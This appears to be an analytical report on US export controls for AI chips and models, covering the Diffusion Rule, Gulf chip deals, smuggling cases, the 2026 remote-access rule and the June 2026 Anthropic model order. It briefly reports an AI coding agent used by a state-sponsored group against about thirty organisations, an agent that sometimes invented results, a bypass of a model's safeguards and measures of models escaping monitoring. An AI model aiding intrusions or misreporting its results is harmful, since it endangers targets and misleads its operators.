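Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, argued in *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration’s Misguided ‘AI Diffusion’ Rule* that it would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat. He also complained that it would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. This was misleading, because BIS had widened an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go to every country in the middle group without a licence.

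His complaint that officials had drafted the rule "in secret" had more substance. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took legal effect before the public could comment. US export control law permits this, and BIS invited comments until the May compliance date, but a worldwide licensing system was unusually large for a rule introduced this way.

Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule, according to Fortune (2025), which reported that Nvidia earned more from sales abroad than at home. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the rule would hurt American chipmakers by ceding strategic markets. These companies stood to lose sales, which is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts, though the forecasts may still be right.

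Many critics expected capped countries to turn to China. But China had few AI chips to sell them in the short term, because Huawei was probably not making enough even for Chinese buyers. A country that gave up American chips in 2025 would probably have had less computing power.

The objection becomes more serious over a longer period. Huawei was increasing production, and a government that had reached an American cap would have had reason to order from it early or help pay for a rival. A country short of chips could also rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company. The ban on relying on Huawei equipment discouraged this, since an operator that chose Chinese chips risked losing access to American ones. Nobody can say which effect would have been stronger, because no country ever reached a cap.

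Some governments may have worried more about who set the limit on chips than about the limit itself. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. A middle-group state could plan only as far as 2027, because BIS said it would review later limits every year with other American departments. The state had no vote in those reviews, whereas a member of an export control regime can block a change to the regime's control list.

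### Non-enforcement and removal

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) quotes the department's view that the policies were "ill-conceived and counterproductive". In the press release, the department also objected that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised to repeal and replace the rule.

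The replacement was slow to come, so the old rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations and BIS kept using parts of it. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China by revising a paragraph from the Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS submitted a new rule for White House review on 26 February. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to the same site's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

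The law firm Pillsbury recounts that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, had meanwhile asked GAO whether the department could set the rule aside with a press release. US law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress, which then has a limited period to overturn it by a special procedure. The department argued that it had only announced the start of a process. In May 2026 GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, which was not yet final. But it found that the order to stop enforcement was itself a rule, because it had already suspended everyone's obligations, and that the department should have sent it to Congress. The decision did not bring the caps into force.

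BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also introduced new controls on remote access and on sales to several countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept both the exception for companies that develop and make chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS can therefore still claim authority over an AI chip made in Taiwan with American technology, wherever the chip is going, though not every such sale needs a licence.

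## The Gulf and Southeast Asia: chip access since the tiers were dropped

On 13 May 2025, while President Trump was in Riyadh, his administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Over the next eighteen months, the United States negotiated large chip sales to the Gulf with individual governments instead of using published country groups and caps. It went back to naming countries in November 2026, when BIS unilaterally began to require licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it feared that chips would reach China through them.

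### Chips in exchange for investment

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have cheap energy and large state investment funds, and both want to host data centres for foreign companies as well as their own. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to both countries, mainly because of their ties to China. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology firms. It gave up both while negotiating a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, announced in April 2024.

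Trump went on to Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced plans for a data-centre campus with a capacity of five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the country would receive the rest. If each chip had the B200's TPP of about 36,000, the annual total would be:

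500,000 × 36,000 = 18 billion TPP

The Diffusion Rule would have capped ordinary licences for the Emirates at 790 million TPP over three years.

In return, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. They also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. This investment promise affected when the chips arrived. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first licences under the agreement came after the Emirates had made definite plans for matching investment, and that they covered American companies' projects but not G42's.

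Nvidia announced during Trump's stop in Riyadh that it would sell 18,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, a new state-owned Saudi AI company. Humain's chief executive later said the company would not buy Huawei equipment. In November 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then authorised Humain and G42 each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

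At 36,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to about 1.26 billion TPP. This is more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap but less than the 1.58 billion it offered to a country that signed an agreement with the United States. The approvals for the two Gulf companies were therefore closer to the old rule than one would expect from the figure of 500,000 chips a year. The main change was that approval now also required investment in the United States.

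David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that diversion from such large sites would be easy to detect, because an inspector could visit a data centre and count the racks. An inspector can tell that way whether chips have been removed, but not who is using them over the internet. Sacks also thought that refusing chips to the Gulf states would push them towards Huawei. The governments did not publish the full terms, so other countries could not work out what they would have to offer for the same treatment.

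The Emirates' position improved further in July 2026, when BIS moved them from group D:4 to the favoured group A:5. Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule restored licence requirements for AI chips going to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added the five named countries. Neither part of that requirement appears to cover the Emirates, but they are still subject to the separate control on remote access by Chinese firms.

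### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports programme

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands took part in the first meeting but did not sign there. Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026, and India followed in February.

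Pax Silica is plurilateral but is not an export control regime. Its members declare that they will protect sensitive technology from countries of concern and reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers. The declaration is not legally binding, contains no common control list and guarantees no one any chips. Unlike the Australia Group, Pax Silica has no published admission criteria, so admission depends largely on whether a government has something to contribute and wants to work with Washington. Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the Emirates and India had all been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group.

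Membership of Pax Silica is a poor guide to which countries can buy AI chips freely. Less than a year after Singapore signed the declaration, BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences for the chips. The Emirates joined later than Singapore and received better treatment.

Trump created the American AI Exports programme by executive order in July 2025. Under the programme, a group of companies can propose a package of chips, data storage, AI models, security measures and applications, and name the countries where it hopes to sell. If the Commerce Department selects the package, the companies can seek government loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. They must still comply with export controls, so a selected package of AI chips for a Malaysian-owned data centre would need a BIS licence under the November rule.

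### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers worked from press reports of particular deals and other signs of a resale market, then had to judge how much of the trade these had missed.

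Even at the median estimate of 140,000 chips, smugglers could have brought in nearly as much computing power as Nvidia sold legally to China through the H20 in 2024. If all the smuggled chips were as powerful as the H100, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion, compared with about 2.4 billion for the million or so H20s that analysts think Nvidia delivered that year. The smuggled total would be lower if many of the chips were older models.

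The Financial Times instead used sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. A rack with eight B200 chips cost about $489,000 there, so $1 billion would buy about 16,000 B200s. Contracts are better evidence than rumours of deals, but the newspaper could examine only the contracts that people showed it.

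Court cases provide the firmest evidence but cover the fewest chips. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty over a scheme to send at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and other destinations. Prosecutors said people involved replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales to China.

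In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers to China. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that the defendants used dummy machines to deceive inspectors. If the prosecutors are right, inspectors who count racks may not be able to confirm even that the chips are still there.

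Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips had been diverted. Hsu's guilty plea showed that some had been. Nvidia has a stronger argument about scale, because the known prosecutions involve far fewer chips than the think tank's median estimate.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The case that drew the most attention to Southeast Asia concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. The company rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, which US export controls generally allowed at the time. Investigators want to know whether it also sent chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence.

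*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang 2026) gives the official chronology from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that passed through its territory to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere.

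BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the listing also covered six firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that officials regard as its affiliates. BIS usually refuses licences for sales to listed companies. The listing can still hurt Megaspeed by also making it harder to get spare parts and updates for the machines it already has.

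Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, blamed Commerce for the delay. Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026) reports him saying that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted Megaspeed listed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

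Democrats in Congress are also examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account based on unnamed officials. In that account, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

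The known dates fit political caution, pressure from a company or an ordinary criminal inquiry, in which investigators may avoid publicly punishing a suspect while they gather evidence. No charges against Megaspeed were public by 1 December 2026. If Megaspeed only rented out chips in Malaysia, it did what BIS had long allowed.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that permission to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules. BIS repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in a Malaysian data centre and use it remotely, since the chip itself was not exported to China.

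BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", as an executive order requires American agencies to do. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two separate licence requirements for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them.

One licence requirement depends on the destination. A seller needs a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

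The other requirement applies worldwide and depends on who will use the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company from a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The headquarters test for direct sales also determines which companies this covers. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions.

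### One data centre and the 12 million threshold

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

For B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, it is about 330.

A Malaysian company might plan a data centre in Johor with 4,000 H100s and agree to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The seller needs a licence because the buyer is a Malaysian company in Malaysia, and separately because of the Chinese customer, whose 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP. The table shows how changes to the plan affect each requirement, assuming the data centre has no other customers from D:5 countries.

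| Plan | Licence needed because of the destination? | Licence needed because of the Chinese customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner; customer rents 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes: 15.8 million TPP |
| Customer rents only 700 H100s | Yes | No: 11.1 million TPP |
| American company owns the data centre; customer rents 1,000 | No, if the seller meets the reporting requirements | Yes |
| French company owns the data centre, which is in France; customer rents 1,000 | No | Yes |
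| Customer rents 500 in Johor and 500 in a linked data centre in Indonesia | Yes, for both countries | Yes: 15.8 million TPP together |
| Customer rents 1,000 for a commercial recommender system | Yes | No |

Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single unit. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to check whether BIS would add their computing power together. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it does not consider them the same threat to security. Online shops use this software to choose which products to show a customer, and social media companies use it to choose videos.

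The second requirement continues to apply after the chips arrive. If the Chinese developer starts with 700 chips and later asks for 1,000, the extra access counts as a new transfer inside Malaysia, and the data centre's owner or operator must get a licence first, even if the operator had no part in the original purchase. A data centre that was already above the threshold when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS's main leverage over a foreign operator that already has its chips is that the operator will eventually want newer ones.

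BIS says it will consider applications under the second requirement case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial to sales of Blackwell chips to China. A Chinese company could therefore, in principle, get permission to rent a chip that it would almost certainly not be allowed to buy.

A customer can do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a customer could have just under 760 of them below the threshold, and the same training run would have taken about five months on that many. Leading developers now use far larger clusters, so a company limited to 760 chips would fall behind them.

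The threshold is low for the data-centre industry, however. A standard server holds eight H100s, so 760 chips fill 95 servers and draw roughly one megawatt. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi is five thousand times larger. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero concludes that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre (Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). Almost all are large enough, but only those that rent enough chips to companies from D:5 countries need the second kind of licence.

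### Why BIS extended the controls to renting

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The headquarters test had covered chips that Chinese firms bought for data centres abroad, but not chips they rented there. If the purpose of the controls is to limit the computing power that Chinese developers can use to train models, it makes little difference whether they buy the chips or rent them. According to Garcia Herrero, Chinese firms dominate the rental market for computing power in Southeast Asia, so the exception was large.

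In 2025 Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill to close the gap by extending export controls to remote access, and the House had passed it. The administration issued its own rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate.

Rented chips may also be easier to control than smuggled ones. BIS has little chance of recovering an H100 once it has reached a Chinese warehouse, but a data centre can end a customer's access in minutes and usually keeps records of who used its machines. This advantage depends on the operator's cooperation.

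The reasons for exempting American buyers are weaker. American courts and investigators can more easily punish a company with its headquarters in the United States, but Hsu's company was American too, so the location of a headquarters does not guarantee against smuggling. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over British or Japanese ones that want to build in Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule had at least let companies from 18 allied countries apply for the same universal authorisation as American firms.

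The rule also makes it harder for some companies to have advanced chips made. A factory must presume that certain advanced designs are export-controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has reduced the ways of showing this when the designer is from a place that needs a licence for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for another purpose could have more trouble getting a Taiwanese factory to make it. Here BIS is worried that Chinese companies will have chips designed abroad, which is a different risk from the diversion of finished Nvidia chips.

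### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Singapore responded on 16 November, before the rule took effect. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details of the rule with American officials. Its statement defended Singapore's reputation but did not directly criticize the rule.

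A few days earlier, in response to the Megaspeed case, Malaysia's trade ministry had said that the country welcomed investment but would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", and that it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips. Malaysia had required permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips since July 2025. This requirement can help stop servers from leaving the country, but it does not cover Chinese customers who use them remotely, for example from Shanghai.

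The governments have much to lose. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars of investment in the region, drawn by its land, electricity and growing digital markets. Garcia Herrero expects the new rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and the companies that finance data centres. An operator that borrowed to build for Chinese customers may now need a licence to serve them, or have to find other tenants. American cloud companies could take some of the space, since they can bring in chips more easily.

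BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that their countries could face consequences including import restrictions, further chip controls and a lower status in the US export control system. In effect, BIS expects these states to help enforce an American policy towards China that they had no part in making. CoCom asked neutral countries for similar help in the 1980s, and the United States rewarded some of them with easier licensing. The summary of the November rule describes penalties for countries that tolerate evasion but includes no steps for any of the five to get off the list.

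### Checking who is using the chips

Data centre operators can count their chips more easily than they can identify everyone who uses them. The Chinese developer in Johor could rent through a company in a third country, which might resell the access through another company. The rule covers indirect access and requires sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns their customers. These investigations will reveal some hidden owners when the operator is careful, but a careless operator has a financial reason not to look very hard.

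A customer could also split its work among several unlinked data centres and stay below 12 million TPP in each. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data quickly. It would work better for answering users' questions or running many small experiments, which do not need all the chips to work together. These are probably the kinds of work in which the US controls have restricted Chinese companies most.

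The exemption for recommender systems creates another difficulty, because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. Some of the largest Chinese users of AI chips do both kinds of work. An operator would have to monitor what its customer was running, which many customers would resist because it could expose their data and business secrets. The chip tracking that Congress is considering would help against smuggling, but it would not show how a rented chip is being used, since the chip stays where it is supposed to be.

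BIS also has few inspectors. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2023 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS will need help from local authorities, but a Malaysian inspector may have no power under Malaysian law to stop a company from renting out computers.

Some operators may also contest the rule in court. Morrison Foerster call its assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal "significant but contestable". An operator that rented chips to a Chinese firm in 2025 could point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold or the treatment of linked data centres.

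Disagreements within the US government may matter as much as the rule's wording. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS must now decide the licence applications under the commerce secretary whom Bessent accused of delaying action against Megaspeed. Because it reviews them case by case, BIS could approve many rentals if Trump wants to preserve his truce with China, or refuse nearly all if the truce breaks down.

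## Model weights and the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

Chip controls limit the computing power a foreign company can use to train and run AI models, but the company can still use a model that another company has trained. It can obtain the model's weights, the numbers the model consists of, and run them on its own chips. Or it can send questions over the internet to a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers. The United States has tried to control both routes, each time unilaterally. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the largest closed models on its control list, but it never enforced the control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two models made by the American company Anthropic. The government lifted that requirement after 18 days.

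### Copying a model

Model weights are stored as a computer file that can be copied and sent over a network, whereas a chip smuggler has to move goods across a border and gives up each chip he sells. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a single hard disk and take under 40 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The owner of a copied file still has the original and may never learn of the copy.

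The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can trace a machine by its serial number and visit the factory that bought it, but they cannot track a file this way. This is mostly right, though a copied model still needs chips to run. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a buyer would need about 20 of them just to hold Kimi K3. Chip controls therefore limit how many people a stolen model can serve, but they would do little to stop an intelligence service that needed only a few racks.

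US export law also exempts most publicly available information. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, do not cover unclassified technology and software once their owner has published them by letting the public obtain and share them without restriction. An American developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a laboratory in Shanghai could instead put them on a public website, where the laboratory could download them.

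The exemption has good reasons behind it. A government can't take back what everyone already has, and the US Constitution protects publication. But the exemption means that a developer's choice to publish, rather than the danger of the model, can determine whether export controls apply.

### Classification 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule introduced the first control on model weights. BIS added an entry to the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size, according to *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* by Akin Gump, another law firm.

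An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, reaching the threshold takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A company with 29,000 H100s would need 100 days to reach the threshold of about 10^26 operations. By a standard estimate, DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, roughly 3% of the threshold.

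BIS also wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule for weights, which let it claim authority over some models trained abroad. For training inside the United States, it warned American cloud companies about customers that were American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Such a subsidiary could pay for a large training run in Texas, for example, and then ask for the weights. The weights would cross a border only when the subsidiary sent them to its parent.

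As Morrison Foerster note, BIS deleted 4E091 from the control list in November 2026, along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

### Capable models below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which Anthropic published two weeks later, suggests that the control would have missed many of the models it was meant to cover. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in it that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under 4E091, Anthropic could have sent those models' weights abroad without a licence.

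In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded the computing threshold. If so, the threshold would have caught the two models that worried officials in June. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but that better methods developed since could produce an equally good model with a third as many. If these outsider's guesses are roughly right, the computation needed for a model as capable as Fable 5 could fall to the threshold within a year.

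The government had to keep raising the computer limits of the 1990s because ordinary machines grew faster. With a limit on training operations, BIS would have to keep lowering it to cover the same abilities, since developers need fewer operations each year to reach them. Each reduction would extend the controls to more developers, many of them with harmless models.

Developers can also improve a model a great deal after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In Kaplan's data, three versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well at the end of that stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model at the first stage, but o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 only 137. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differed. A threshold that counts operations from every stage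 would include the later training but would not measure how much ability each operation added.

Kaplan proposes pacing AI development using tests of what finished models can do and measures of how well they can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. He does not propose these for export licensing. An export office could use similar tests, but they would be harder to apply than a limit on training operations. A developer can count its own training operations and work out whether it needs a licence, whereas somebody would have to test each model for dangerous abilities and decide how much ability was too much.

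### From the 12 June letter to the 30 June reversal

In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies an early version of Mythos so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to voluntarily submit new models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Soon afterwards, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to the public.

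On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company, with immediate effect, to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 inside or outside the United States. Officials had reportedly learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic could not quickly separate American users from foreign ones, so by midnight it had switched off both models worldwide. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that it would comply, but that the weaknesses officials had found were minor and that other public models could produce the same results. Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in the matter, also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new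 model releases.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without a public order.

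The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Global Trade Alert's *Government lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records. The public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, and Anthropic began working with officials to give Mythos 5 to more organisations, including some abroad.

### Deemed exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow. The department does not have to consult the public first, and it has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

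The letter covered foreigners in the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An American firm that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in California has legally exported them to Canada. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. The June letter did not distinguish between nationalities, although for most technology the need for a licence depends on the person's country. A release to a Canadian is far less likely to need one than a release to a Chinese citizen.

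Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the models' answers, or any use of the models. The law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would apply mainly to foreign employees who work with the models directly, and some of those employees might be the people best able to repair the safeguards.

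A model's individual answers could also count as technology, which the law defines to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be an export even though the model stayed in the United States. This theory would support a ban on such answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not block them, which was disputed. In his letter, Lutnick identified neither the dangerous answers nor the controlled items they might help someone make.

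### Whether remote use is an export

The broadest theory is that a foreigner who types a question and receives a reply has received an export of the model. BIS's advisory opinions on rented computing power weigh against this theory, and the same reasoning covers software customers use remotely, provided they receive no controlled technology or source code. Michael Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would be largely unnecessary if the government already had power over remote access, although Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about existing powers.

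Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on BIS's definition of a release. BIS explained in 2016 that a release requires a foreigner to learn something about the underlying technology, and that the possibility of access is not enough. A user of Fable 5 does not see any of the model's weights, source code or design.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. If users can copy much of a model's ability this way, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that programmers wrote. It would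 be odd to ignore that risk for ordinary programs and yet treat every user's access to a model as an export because of the risk of distillation.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, both narrow for such a wide order. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, and gives no clear basis for refusing a hospital in Canada or a bank in France. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services for Russia, but it bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

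Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order a week later. In its November rule on rented chips, BIS required licences for the chips that go into a data centre, so it did not have to claim that a person in Shanghai who uses those chips remotely has received an export.

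### Allies refused along with rivals

The June 2026 order restricted access to Americans, so no state could qualify by signing a treaty, improving its customs service or joining an alliance. A British cyber defence agency was as ineligible as a Russian military laboratory. By contrast, CoCom's members had aimed their embargo at a list of communist countries, and the Diffusion Rule had put 18 allies in its top group for chips.

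According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access within days. Governments at the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warns that such a scheme could widen the gap in cyber security between participating countries and everyone else.

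Woodward and Rogoyski draw a harsher conclusion for states without a leading AI developer. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts, so any that come to rely on a foreign model for defence will depend on permission that another government can withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most states can train their own models, because the cost of the most advanced ones grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running some models on domestic computers, sharing resources with neighbours and keeping open-weight models in reserve. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if relations with the developer's country break down.

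The order was awkward for an administration trying to sell American AI abroad. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that it undercut that effort when other countries already wanted more control over the AI they use. Foreign ministries choosing between American services and Chinese open-weight models had now seen an American service disappear overnight. The damage is limited because the order was short-lived, but the government did not rule out sending another.

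### The security case and its critics

Officials had some reason to worry about what capable models could do for a hostile state. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, although it sometimes invented results and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Mythos was much better at finding unknown weaknesses in software.

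Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the legal case for acting quickly. The argument is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if a foreign service might be obtaining a dangerous capability, it is prudent to stop the release first and argue about the technical evidence later. Rozenshtein reports David Sacks's account that the government first asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company refused. The White House called the order "a last resort", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

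Even the ban on allies had some logic. Chinese buyers have obtained chips through companies in third countries, and opening an account with an AI company is much easier than setting up a business that imports servers. A ban on Chinese users alone would have been easy to evade from Canada. But a foreign intelligence service could also use an American front company or a stolen American account, so nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous. In practice, the ban also shut out Americans.

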